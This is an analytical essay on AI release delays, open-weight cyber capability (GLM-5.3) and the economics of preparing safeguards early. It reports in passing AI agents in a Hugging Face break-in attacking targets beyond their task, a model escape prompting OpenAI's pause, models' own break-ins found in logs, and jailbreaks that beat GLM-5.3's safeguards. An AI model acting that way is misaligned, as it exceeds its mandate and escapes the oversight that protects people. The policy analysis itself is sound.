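On 14 August the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download). Z.ai offered it only to trusted partners at first, according to *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026). A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, believed this was the first time a Chinese developer had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying the release of weights (*China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence*, 2026).

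Z.ai's delay lasted 46 days at most. The model was out by 29 September, and Fasano and colleagues reported that, like Mythos Preview, it could build complete, working exploits on its own. Simple techniques got past its safeguards 64 to 100 per cent of the time in their simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards.

Z.ai had said that it screened risky requests, monitored the model's work and trained it to refuse malicious tasks. But anyone who downloads the weights can remove these protections, just as a thief could with stolen weights. Delaying the release of an open-weight model therefore mainly gives other people time to prepare. Even a long delay does much less for the developer's own safeguards.

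According to Constantin's October summary, Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at cyber exploits. Anthropic competes with the model's developer, Z.ai, and has an interest in drawing attention to Z.ai's weak safeguards, but outside tests broadly support the claim that the model is strong. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, had already called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. The security firm Irregular found that it completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. This was Irregular's best result for an openly available model, but still behind the leading models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

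Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 scored at the level the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier on Epoch AI's hacking index. That puts it either level with Mythos Preview or slightly behind it, depending on the date one counts from. It therefore seems fair to say that GLM-5.3 "nearly matched" Mythos Preview at writing exploits, but this is probably generous for carrying out a whole attack.

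How long the lead lasted depends on when one starts the clock:

| Days from | To GLM-5.3's announcement, 14 August | To Anthropic's analysis of it, 29 September |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Staff begin using Mythos Preview, 24 February | 171 | 217 |
| Anthropic announces it, 7 April | 129 | 175 |
| Anthropic releases Fable 5, 9 June | 66 | 112 |

Anthropic had a lead of roughly six to seven months, counted from the day its staff had the capability. Its cyber-defence partners had a lead of four to six months, and they kept their advantage after June because the public version came with classifiers. Comparing only public releases gives a lead of two to four months.

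### How far behind open-weight models are

Other estimates of the lag are similar. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published before GLM-5.3 came out, found that the best open-weight models were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months. AISI thought its setup slightly underestimated the open models, because it hadn't tried to get the best possible performance out of them.

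AISI also warned that its result didn't predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Judging by GLM-5.3, they largely did, in about the usual time.

The copies are cheaper to run, too. AISI paid roughly $85 for a full-length attempt at one of its simulated network attacks with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, and estimated that the same attempt with GLM-5.2 would cost $46. An attacker on a fixed budget could make nearly twice as many attempts with GLM-5.2, although it didn't get as far into the network as Opus 4.6.

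The gap is narrower on general ability. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had been four months behind on average since January. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used a different index and put the lag at about three months on 3 December. The leading open-weight model then was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

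Raschka measured from the first public model to reach each score, and notes that companies may have had equally good private models earlier. Amodei gives a longer lead, possibly because he can see Anthropic's private models, but he still estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

Holding a model back keeps its capabilities from attackers only until a rival releases an equally capable model without safeguards. If the safeguard needs R more months of work when the model is ready, and the rival's release is B months away, then attackers will have the capability for R − B months before the developer finishes, whenever R is larger than B. With a six-month lead, a developer that already knows how to build classifiers has time to build another, which takes two to four months. A developer building its first classifier, which might take a year,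 would still have six months of work left when the rival's model came out.

Once attackers can use a rival's model for the same kind of attack, finishing the classifier does little to stop it. The developer has a reason to keep waiting only if its own model is still clearly more dangerous than any model the public can download. Withholding the model may extend the developer's lead a little, since rivals can't train on the model's answers.

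### Adaptation buffers

The policy researcher Helen Toner calls the time between when a capability first appears and when it becomes widely available the "adaptation buffer". In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she argues that developers and governments should use this time to prepare, because they can't permanently stop a capability from spreading.

Although the best AI model gets more expensive to build every year, matching any fixed level of ability gets cheaper. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster today may run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium, until the traces in ordinary soil were enough and inspectors had to watch anyone with a large plot of land. Controls on AI misuse would likewise become more intrusive and less effective over time.

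For hacking, Toner suggests using the time to help operators of critical infrastructure rework their security, to build defensive tools with the best models before attackers have them, and to plan how the economy would recover from a major attack. For biology, Toner's suggestions include screening DNA orders and expanding disease monitoring. Toner isn't an expert in either field and offers these as examples of the scale of work required. Most of the work falls to governments, hospitals and software companies. If they do nothing, a developer can withhold its model for six months and gain very little.

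Developers can gain more time to build safeguards by keeping powerful models private for longer. Forecasters can also help by recognising sooner that a capability is coming, so that preparation starts before any model has it. Unlike a delay, a forecast doesn't require anyone to hold back a product, but it has to be convincing enough for hospitals and power companies to spend money preparing for a danger that doesn't exist yet.

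Toner doubts the approach would be enough if several new dangers arrived within a few years. It also isn't meant for AI that acts against human wishes. Societies have long experience adapting to criminals with better tools, but none dealing with machines more capable than people.

The months after Mythos Preview were a test of this idea, with mixed results. Finding 10,000 flaws makes people safer only once the repairs reach their computers. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, studied the interval between a programmer publishing a fix and users receiving the update. During that interval, anyone can read the fix and work out what was wrong. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser, at about $1,000 each, and the attacks would have needed only one click from a victim.

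Software companies therefore have to shorten the interval as well as fix the flaws. Otherwise, attackers can use a burst of repairs to learn where to look for flaws.

A wave of critical vulnerabilities appeared in October 2026, which some people called "Black October". *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes it as the moment when AI's cyber risks began to materialise. Emergency responders were under strain, but Lambert thinks this looks like the system working, with more people and money going into repairs. The number of known vulnerabilities was still rising steeply, and Lambert expects it to take a long time to level off. A rising count is ambiguous, because it includes flaws that defenders found but no attacker would have. Either way, defenders clearly hadn't finished preparing when their lead time ran out.

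Open-weight models also help defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models broke in. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thinks that systems which stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic in the same article, calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't adapt that quickly. Papadatos's argument seems the stronger one for organisations that are slow to update their software, which are also those that most need the buffer.

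### Three more delays in late 2026

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) describes several further delays at Anthropic. The company had paused general releases of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which weren't yet good enough for more capable models. It had also delayed full internal use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. Johnson (2026) quotes both passages in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*.

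Anthropic had also postponed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve weight security and the model's alignment. Johnson describes the six weeks as a delay to a release, but in the essay, as StanislavKrym (2026) quotes it in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, the delay is to pre-training. Amodei may extend the delay if progress on safety and security isn't good enough by January.

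Anthropic matched each delay to the safeguard that was late. It held back releases until the classifiers were ready, internal use until the monitoring was, and the next training run until weight security was. No incident prompted it to postpone the run, whereas OpenAI's September pause followed a model's escape. Anthropic had no next-generation model to test when it decided that generation needed stronger security, so in effect it used an early trigger.

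Six weeks is still very little time to improve the security of model weights. Anthropic's ASL-3 protections probably took one to two years, and even a developer that had already built everything SL5 requires would need three to six months to activate it. A six-week delay makes sense if the improvements were already nearly finished. Otherwise, January will probably be too early.

Outsiders can't easily tell how much the delay changed. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished a round of pre-training and would spend the next few weeks on post-training anyway. Another replied that, after such a public statement, an employee would expose a fake delay. The outside evaluators whom Anthropic now gives employee-like access, including METR and SecureBio, could check more directly if they saw both the current training schedule and the one from before the decision.

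The delay also does little to slow AI progress, according to the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that it sets back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, but thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's research continues during the delay, so when the run starts in January, the company will have better methods than it had in November and can make up most of the lost time.

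That is a fair criticism of the delay as a way to slow AI down, but it matters less for security. Nobody can steal weights that don't exist, so the delay postpones the risk of theft by the full six weeks. It also gives the security team more time to prepare before the weights exist.

### How much to slow down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay from September, Amodei (2026) wants to slow progress across the industry so that work on preventing harm has time to keep up. Amodei gives two reasons. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second is the break-in at Hugging Face, in which a group of AI agents attacked targets unrelated to their task. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group with similar motives could take over many of the internet's computers.

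Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about how a capable one might go wrong. Today's models can teach them a great deal. If slowing down gave researchers even an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of ability, and they used it well, Amodei believes they could greatly reduce the danger. The plan has three parts:

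1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access, so that others can check its promises.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first part on its own. The second needs government support, because some forms of coordination between competitors are legally difficult.

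Lifland welcomes the direction but thinks the risks can't become very small without many years of slowdown. That is far longer than America's lead over China, so a slowdown of that length would probably take an international agreement. The AI Futures Project would have the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it was serious, and then negotiate. If the negotiations failed and China was determined to race, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing the race. Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

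The disagreement is about how long the safety work will take, and nobody has a reliable estimate. If researchers need a year or two, American companies could get some of that time from their lead over China and from domestic coordination. If they need ten years, a delay that doesn't include China will end long before the work is finished.

Both sides like the idea of a waiting period, during which a company may not use a new frontier model to improve later ones. Amodei suggests that the law require 60 to 90 days at first. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. These are medians with wide uncertainty, and Lifland generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

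Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait, Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. If Anthropic kept doing this throughout the transition, Lifland would expect the waits to postpone the same milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively. That is several times the effect of the six-week delay in pre-training, although each wait is only a third as long. The waits add up because every new model has one, and they hold back the research itself.

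Amodei and Lifland disagree about the main way to slow AI development. Amodei would rather have the government block new models until their safeguards are ready, because this rewards companies for building safeguards quickly. Lifland prefers a cap on the computing power that companies use for AI research. Amodei's approach has the advantage of that incentive, but it requires someone to judge whether each model's safeguards are good enough, and developers have struggled to settle much narrower questions about their own models. An inspector can check a cap on computing power without answering such questions.

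### What a delay costs

Holding a model back delays its benefits as well as its dangers. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. If that is even partly right, slowing the whole field by a year would lead to many deaths that AI could have prevented. Delaying one company's product by a few weeks does much less harm, especially while customers can still use the previous model.

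Delay may also help less careful companies. Amodei has described Anthropic's strategy as a "race to the top", in which a successful company shows that safe practices are affordable and competitors copy them. A company that falls behind has less influence over its competitors. If its customers move to a rival with weaker safeguards, the delay doesn't protect anyone.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that a company racing to stay in front makes everyone else race too. Mowshowitz also considers Anthropic's best practices badly inadequate, and so thinks getting rivals to copy them isn't worth the extra speed. Amodei admits that leading accelerates the field. He also admits that the strategy of influencing rivals still works to some extent from behind, though less well. This second admission weakens the case against short delays, because a company that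 drops from first to a close second keeps some of its influence.

The argument about rivals is much stronger against long delays than against short ones. If the nearest competitor is three months behind, a company can wait six weeks and still release the most capable model. If it waits a year, customers and attackers will have had a competitor's model that is at least as good, and perhaps less well protected, for about nine months. Amodei estimates that Anthropic's direct American competitors are rarely more than a few months behind, so a company acting alone can't wait much longer than that without losing the lead.

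Longer delays need rules that also cover competitors, including those that publish their models' weights. The White House's voluntary framework includes cyber-risk reviews of some closed frontier models, but The Next Web reported in August that it didn't yet cover open models like GLM-5.3.

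## Weighing the cost of preparing for a capability that never appears

Preparing for a dangerous capability that will probably never appear can still be worthwhile if the harm from being late would far exceed the cost of preparing. A safeguard that costs a few hundred million dollars can be worth building even if the capability is quite unlikely to appear. The most expensive safeguards, such as data centres that can keep out a foreign intelligence service, are worthwhile only under assumptions that nobody can check.

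### What early preparation costs

The obvious cost is money, from the salaries of a classifier team to the tens of billions of dollars that Nevo's secure data centres would need. A developer can recover very little of it if the threat never arrives.

Staff time may matter more, because the people who build a safeguard could be doing other safety work. Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy, says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people had to work on the ASL-3 classifiers. Engineers had to fit them into the production systems and keep them cheap to run. Other staff handled complaints, judged customers' requests for exemptions and made sure that partners offering Claude on their own platforms ran the same classifiers. Karnofsky isn't sure the result was worth the effort.

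Safeguards can burden users and researchers. Classifiers block some harmless requests, and strict security slows everyone's work. A developer can at least remove these burdens by switching the safeguards off.

A developer may also prepare for the wrong threat. The classifiers Anthropic launched in 2025 covered only biological weapons, but a year later its most urgent problem was hacking, which needed new rules and new tests.

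### A break-even rule

Suppose that preparing costs K, the capability appears with probability p, and being late costs H. A developer that prepares pays K whatever happens. One that doesn't prepare loses H if the capability appears and nothing if it doesn't, an average loss of pH. Preparing now pays when

pH > K

The break-even probability is K/H, where K is the cost of the safeguard and H is the cost of being late. In a hypothetical case where the safeguard costs $200 million and being late would cost $5 billion, preparing is worthwhile if the capability has more than a 4 per cent chance of appearing.

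If each such capability had a 10 per cent chance of appearing, a developer that prepared for ten of them would spend $2 billion and, on average, see one appear. Most of the spending would look wasted, but not preparing would have cost $5 billion on average.

Some of the work may be useful even if the capability never appears. If a share s of K is useful anyway, the break-even probability falls to (1 − s)K/H. Other changes to the example raise it:

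| Assumption | Break-even probability |
| --- | --- |
| The original example | 4% |
| Three-quarters of the spending is useful anyway | 1% |
| The safeguard prevents only half the harm | 8% |
| The same resources would have prevented $600 million of harm elsewhere | 12% |
| The company itself bears only a tenth of the harm | 40% |

The 12 per cent figure reflects opportunity cost. If the same staff and money could have prevented $600 million of harm from another danger, the developer's real cost is $600 million.

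The 40 per cent figure shows why a company that counts only its own costs and benefits may reasonably skip preparation that society would want. Gollier and Treich (2003) also explain why precautionary policies are unlikely to emerge in a competitive economy.

H is only the extra loss from a safeguard being late, which may be much less than the damage the capability could do. If a misuse classifier is late, the developer can hold the model back, and H is roughly the revenue and other benefits lost during the delay. If weight security is late, holding back a finished model doesn't stop thieves from taking its weights, so H includes the harm from a theft.

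### The value of waiting

The rule treats the choice as now or never, but a developer can often wait and find out more. The economists Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that waiting has a value of its own when one of the choices can't be undone. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, explains the idea with an owner who must decide whether to develop a piece of land or preserve it. If the owner develops it now, it stays developed. If the owner preserves it now, either use is still possible later, when the owner will know what each is worth. The value of keeping that choice open is

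option value = E[max(D, N)] − max(E[D], E[N])

D and N are the later benefits of development and preservation, and E is the average over all possible outcomes. E[max(D, N)] is the average benefit of choosing after learning the facts, while max(E[D], E[N]) is the average benefit of choosing now, based only on the averages. The first is never less than the second, because the owner can always ignore the new information.

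For example, suppose that development will later be worth $100 million, while preservation will be worth either $160 million or nothing, with equal chances. Preservation is then worth $80 million on average, which is less than development. But an owner who waits to find out will preserve the land if preservation is worth $160 million and develop it otherwise, for an average of $130 million. The option to wait is worth $30 million, so developing now makes sense only if it earns at least that much extra in the meantime.

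The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, points out that the costs of a policy can be irreversible too. An AI developer can't get back stolen weights or the money it spent on a secure data centre. Fisher shows that the formula for preserving land is equivalent to the standard one for a firm deciding whether to sink money into a factory. The same reasoning therefore favours delaying both the data centre and the model that would need it.

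A company can argue consistently for delaying both a model's training and its security until it knows more. If it trains the model on schedule and delays only the security, it is applying that argument only where waiting saves money. The information it is waiting for may also come too late. The Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before development* warns that a developer might discover that a model is dangerous only after creating it, when someone could already steal it.

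To be worthwhile, waiting also has to produce information. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) note in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed knowledge arrives with time, whatever the owner does. An AI developer can learn some things this way, such as whether its rivals' models keep improving, but it can learn others only by doing the work. Anthropic, for example, had to build a prototype classifier to learn how many harmless requests the classifier would refuse. The economists Crouzet and Eberly show that when a firm can learn a project's value only by investing in it, uncertainty can be a reason to invest sooner.

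### When better knowledge is on its way

Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, found that the prospect of better evidence can be a reason for more caution now, though people often treat it as a reason to wait. In their model, people consume a product over two periods, and it may turn out to be harmful. The damage depends on how much of it has built up. Gollier and colleagues compare two societies that face the same risk, but only one expects its scientists to learn more about it before the second period. They ask which society should consume less at the start.

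Better information has two opposing effects. A society that will learn more can adjust its later consumption more efficiently, so it expects to be better off and can afford to consume more now. But its later consumption will also depend more on what the scientists find, and a prudent society responds to a more uncertain future by consuming less now. Caution wins when

P > 2A

Here A measures how much people dislike risk, and P, called prudence, measures how strongly they save when the future becomes more uncertain. If v is the benefit people get from consumption, then A = −v″/v′ and P = −v‴/v″.

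Economists often assume that people have constant relative risk aversion, γ, meaning that they dislike a gamble over a given percentage of their consumption equally whether they are rich or poor. At consumption c, this gives A = γ/c and P = (γ + 1)/c. The prospect of learning then favors caution when γ + 1 > 2γ, which means when γ is below 1. When γ is exactly 1, it makes no difference.

Published estimates of γ range from 0.1 to 100, so this result doesn't settle the question. These preferences belong to a broader family. Outside that family, the condition is decisive only if the risk is small or has just two possible outcomes.

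Irreversibility strengthens the case for caution. Gollier and colleagues added a rule that people can't remove the accumulated product faster than it decays. In a numerical example with γ at 0.5, better information cut initial consumption from 10 to 4 without this rule and from 10 to less than 2 with it. When γ was 1, irreversibility alone was enough to reduce consumption if people expected to learn a lot. When γ was 2, the effects opposed each other, so consumption could rise or fall.

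In AI, the closest match to consuming the product is releasing powerful models, and nobody can take back published weights. So the result applies more directly to how quickly to release models than to how much to spend on safeguards. It also covers only the effect of expecting to learn, so a society with a high γ may still have other good reasons to be careful.

### Long lead times make waiting less attractive

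A developer that waits for better evidence must still have time to act on it. Bar-Ilan, Sulem and Zanello (2000), in *Time-to-Build and Capacity Choice*, studied when an electricity company should build new plants if it doesn't know how demand will grow. Greater uncertainty made it better to wait when construction took one year. It mattered much less when construction took eight years, and under plausible assumptions it was then a reason to start slightly sooner. *Time-to-build and the inverse U-shape investment-uncertainty relationship* similarly reports that longer lags widen the range over which more uncertainty encourages investment.

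The comparison with AI is imperfect. The electricity company expects demand to grow, so it will probably need the plant eventually, whereas a developer may never need the safeguard.

Lead times still matter when the danger is unlikely, as another invented example shows. Suppose a capability has a 10 per cent chance of appearing, and will appear in exactly 18 months if it does. A test in six months will show for certain whether it is coming. The safeguard costs $200 million, which the developer pays when it starts, and each month of lateness costs $500 million, so ten months would cost the same $5 billion as before. The average costs are:

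| Lead time | Start now | Wait for the test, then build only if needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 months | $200 million | $20 million |
| 12 months | $200 million | $20 million |
| 18 months | $200 million | $320 million |
| 36 months | $1,100 million | $1,220 million |

If the lead time is 12 months or less, the developer can wait to find out whether the capability will appear and still finish on time. If it is longer than about 16 months, starting now is cheaper, even though the capability has a 90 per cent chance of never appearing.

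The developer may be able to do better by starting only part of the work. Suppose the first six months of the 18-month safeguard are design work that costs $20 million. The developer can do this while it waits for the test, then spend the other $180 million only if the capability is coming. The average cost falls to $38 million, and the safeguard is still on time. Nevo's programme for secure data centres, which starts with studies and small pilot facilities, would let the government stop early in much the same way.

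Real tests rarely give results this clear, and even the long laboratory trial that Anthropic supported was ambiguous. A developer that plans to wait for test results also needs a plan in case they are inconclusive.

### The evidence dilemma

Governments face the same choice, which the first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) called the "evidence dilemma". Early measures may prove unnecessary, but a government that waits might be unable to reduce the risk if capabilities advance suddenly.

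Bengio and colleagues emphasise the danger of entrenching measures that don't work. This is a stronger objection to acting early than waste alone, because a developer can abandon a useless safeguard, but a bad law can remain a burden for years and take up effort needed for a better one.

The 2025 edition suggests that risk management policies may ease the dilemma. Some require safeguards when new evidence of danger appears, while others require developers to show that a model is safe before releasing it. The difference matters most when the evidence stays unclear, as it did with Claude Opus 4. Developers would then never have to add safeguards under the first kind of policy, and could not release the model under the second.

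Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that demanding too much evidence leads governments to systematically neglect some risks. They point out that calls for evidence helped delay action on tobacco around 1965 and on fossil fuels around 1985. They recommend starting with rules that help people identify and study the risks, and propose 15 goals for such rules.

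This is a good way to make waiting more useful, and it should cost much less than building every safeguard in advance. The historical examples are a less persuasive guide to how much evidence to demand. Both dangers turned out to be real, so the examples don't show how often demanding evidence prevents a costly mistake.

### Did fixed requirements distort Anthropic's safety work?

Karnofsky's account describes the burden that preparation placed on a company. Karnofsky thinks developers should reduce risk as much as possible for each unit of "business pain". A burdensome requirement that achieves little takes safety staff away from more important work. People are also tempted to follow its wording and ignore its purpose, and they may turn against safety policies in general.

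Karnofsky considers ASL-3 security a mixed success. It led Anthropic to build up its security staff, but the company concentrated on protecting model weights, particularly by limiting how fast data could leave. Karnofsky thinks the limits were a reasonable bet but worries that Anthropic neglected many small improvements that would have protected it against a wider range of threats. The lapses of spring 2026 fit this concern, because limits on outgoing data would not have stopped contractors from misusing an access key or staff from misconfiguring a publishing system.

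The next level, ASL-4, caused more trouble because staff generally understood it to require protection against state-backed attackers, and Anthropic's leadership thought models could plausibly reach its thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to build that protection in time without pausing development or doing something nearly as drastic. Staff could either try long shots that would probably waste a lot of effort, or make gradual improvements and hope the requirement wouldn't apply soon.

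Finding that a model had crossed the threshold would have obliged Anthropic to pause or slow down. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant capabilities, but did not believe the company had made unreasonable judgements. Karnofsky now prefers targets that are ambitious but achievable, and likens this to a runner who gets a better time by chasing a personal record rather than a world record.

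One commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* drew the opposite lesson. The commenter argued that if Anthropic felt pressure to understate risks, people should doubt its ability to govern itself, and that Anthropic had relieved this pressure by dropping a protection, its promise to pause. Karnofsky replied that people often feel pressure not to admit they were wrong, and that this doesn't prove a failure of governance. The commenter also argued that companies should be more careful when the risk is hard to measure, but that Anthropic had responded to this difficulty by giving up its firm limits.

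Another commenter agreed that Anthropic could never have met the ASL-4 security standard but thought the promise had done harm. Some people had based their strategies on the belief that AI companies could keep their weights safe from China.

This commenter also guessed that the AI safety field had put about 60 per cent of its talent and funding into testing models and securing conditional promises, and thought more of it should have gone into campaigning for direct limits on AI. Karnofsky disagreed, saying that work on testing came before the promises and that most people in AI safety did neither. The commenter first thought Anthropic's policy had driven most of the safety-related work there, but later lowered the estimate to perhaps 15 to 20 per cent. Nobody in the exchange had measured these shares, so the amount of other work given up could be large or fairly small.

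Karnofsky makes a good case against setting detailed requirements years ahead, when nobody knows which safeguards will be feasible or most useful. His argument is weaker against preparing early. The pressure to misjudge risk arose because a single finding could have halted the company's main work. Staff have much less reason to dispute a test result if it only requires them to start building safeguards early. Karnofsky also credits the old policy with making Anthropic's models harder to jailbreak than they would otherwise have been.

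### How much depends on guesses

K is the easiest of the three numbers in the break-even rule to estimate, although developers rarely publish the cost of taking staff from other work. The probability p is much harder. It is the chance that the capability appears before a safeguard started later would be ready, so estimating it requires forecasts of both AI progress and how long the safeguard would take to build. Developers also have few opportunities to learn from their mistakes, because they may never find out whether a model had the capability they prepared for.

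H is probably the least reliable estimate, because a rare catastrophe can account for nearly all of it. If being late usually does no harm but has a 1 per cent chance of causing a $500 billion disaster, H is $5 billion. If the chance is really 0.1 per cent, H falls to $500 million and the break-even probability in the original example rises from 4 to 40 per cent. For something that has never happened, no one can reliably tell a chance of 1 in 100 from 1 in 1,000 using existing evidence.

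Estimating H also requires a dollar value for each death. At $10 million per death, an H of $5 billion equals 500 deaths, far fewer than a successful biological attack could cause.

The table shows how the break-even probability changes with H for the $200 million safeguard and for a secure data centre that costs $20 billion:

| Cost of being late (H) | $200 million safeguard | Same safeguard, three-quarters useful anyway | $20 billion data centre |
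| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $500 million | 40% | 10% | Never worthwhile |
| $5 billion | 4% | 1% | Never worthwhile |
| $50 billion | 0.4% | 0.1% | 40% |
| $500 billion | 0.04% | 0.01% | 4% |

Someone who thinks the capability has a 10 per cent chance of appearing should pay for the $200 million safeguard if being late would cost more than $2 billion. For the data centre, being late would have to cost more than $200 billion. Two people who agree on every test result could still disagree about whether to build it if their estimates of the cost of being late differ.

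## Safeguards that pay off whichever capability appears

Some safeguards are worth building even if no dangerous AI capability ever appears, so a company or government can start on them without a forecast. Repairing critical software is the clearest example. Most safeguards that AI developers build for themselves would not quite be worth building if no such capability appeared, and the most expensive ones would be far from worth it.

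### What counts as no-regret

A no-regret safeguard is worth its cost even if the particular capability that prompted it never appears. Suppose a safeguard costs K and has other benefits worth B, such as preventing ordinary crime. It is no-regret if

B ≥ K

This test doesn't use the chance that the capability appears or the harm from being late, the two numbers in the break-even rule that nobody can estimate well. K has to include the value of whatever else the same staff could have achieved.

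A low-regret safeguard costs slightly more than its other benefits are worth. A $20 million logging system is no-regret if it saves engineers $25 million by helping them trace ordinary faults. If it saves only $15 million, the developer may regret spending the other $5 million, but a large company would hardly notice the loss. By contrast, a $20 billion data centre with $1 billion of other benefits could leave its owner with a $19 billion loss.

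The idea comes from climate policy, where planners call a measure no-regret if it is worth taking whether or not the climate changes. A city that might face droughts can repair its leaking water pipes, which saves money even if no drought comes. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) compares restricting AI capabilities to cutting carbon emissions, and preparing society for them to adapting to a warmer climate. It cites an OECD estimate that 27 per cent of climate finance goes on adaptation.

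Robust decision-making, a planning method that researchers at RAND helped develop, sets a looser standard. Planners test each option against many possible futures and look for one that does acceptably in nearly all of them, even if another option would do better in the most likely future. A robust plan can include safeguards that turn out to be unnecessary, as long as the waste is tolerable.

### Testing eight candidates

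The table rates eight safeguards in three futures: a biological danger appears, a hacking danger appears, or neither does. "Partly" means the safeguard has some value but probably not enough to cover its cost. The last column depends on the future with neither danger. The ratings are judgements because good cost figures are scarce.

| Safeguard | Biological danger | Hacking danger | Neither | Rating |
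| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic weight security | Yes | Yes | Yes | No-regret |
| Logging | Yes | Yes | Partly | Low-regret |
| Incident team | Yes | Yes | Partly | Low-regret |
| Classifier software with replaceable rules | Yes | Yes | Partly | Low-regret |
| Access for vetted users | Yes | Yes | No | Low-regret |
| Patching critical software | Partly | Yes | Yes | No-regret |
| Screening DNA orders | Yes | No | Partly | Probably low-regret |
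| Disease surveillance | Yes | No | Yes | Probably no-regret |

The hacking danger has largely arrived. Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.6 try to turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks, and the model succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times. Imagining a future with neither danger is still a useful test of safeguards, because the next capability people fear may never appear.

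Basic security for model weights mostly consists of measures that careful companies already use, including many that have never trained an AI model. This is good evidence that the measures pay for themselves. They also protect customers' data and trade secrets from ordinary criminals. The financial case is weaker at RAND's higher security levels, where the extra protection is mainly against governments.

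Logging has already proved useful against hacking, since Anthropic found four break-ins by its models when it searched old transcripts. For biology, logs could reveal that a customer had been asking for help with a weapon for weeks. Even if neither danger appears, engineers could use logs to trace faults and catch models cheating on tests. However, storage costs money and customers lose some privacy. Monitoring everything as it happens is much harder to justify as a safeguard for every case, because it takes so much computing power.

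Any company that runs large computer systems will have leaks and failures, so it will probably find a use for a list of emergency contacts and a tested off switch even if no dangerous AI capability appears. Including these in incident response for AI therefore adds almost no expense. Keeping specialists in AI misuse on call day and night is harder to justify if there is no misuse to deal with.

A classifier's rules about pathogens don't help against hackers, but developers should be able to reuse the software for generating examples, training the classifier and connecting it to a product. That may be one reason Anthropic's second build went faster than its first. Developers can also use the same software for other purposes, such as Anthropic's classifier against distillation, which protects the company's business whether or not the model is dangerous.

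Vetting users is useful only if the developer has something to withhold from the public. Setting it up early wastes little if it proves unnecessary, but only because the developer can start with a small team and a written procedure, then expand if classifiers begin to block work that legitimate researchers need to do.

Critical software needs patching whatever AI can do, because criminals were attacking it long before language models existed. In a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan describe how society coped with early internet worms, programs that spread by themselves between computers. Software companies paid people to report flaws, built safer browsers and operating systems, and got better at testing and patching. Governments didn't restrict access to computers. The same work helps slightly against biological attacks by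 protecting hospital and laboratory computers.

DNA screening checks orders for custom-made genetic material, so that a supplier can refuse to make part of a dangerous virus. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that screening helps whether or not the attacker uses AI. How much it helps without AI depends on how likely such an attack would be. The benefit is small if almost nobody would try one, but screening probably doesn't cost much.

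Natural outbreaks will continue whatever AI can do, which strengthens the case for disease surveillance. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor note the long-standing argument that governments spend far too little on preventing pandemics. If that is right, spending more on surveillance would be worthwhile even if AI never helps anyone make a weapon, though this doesn't justify unlimited spending. Surveillance also doesn't protect against hacking.

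### The case for resilience

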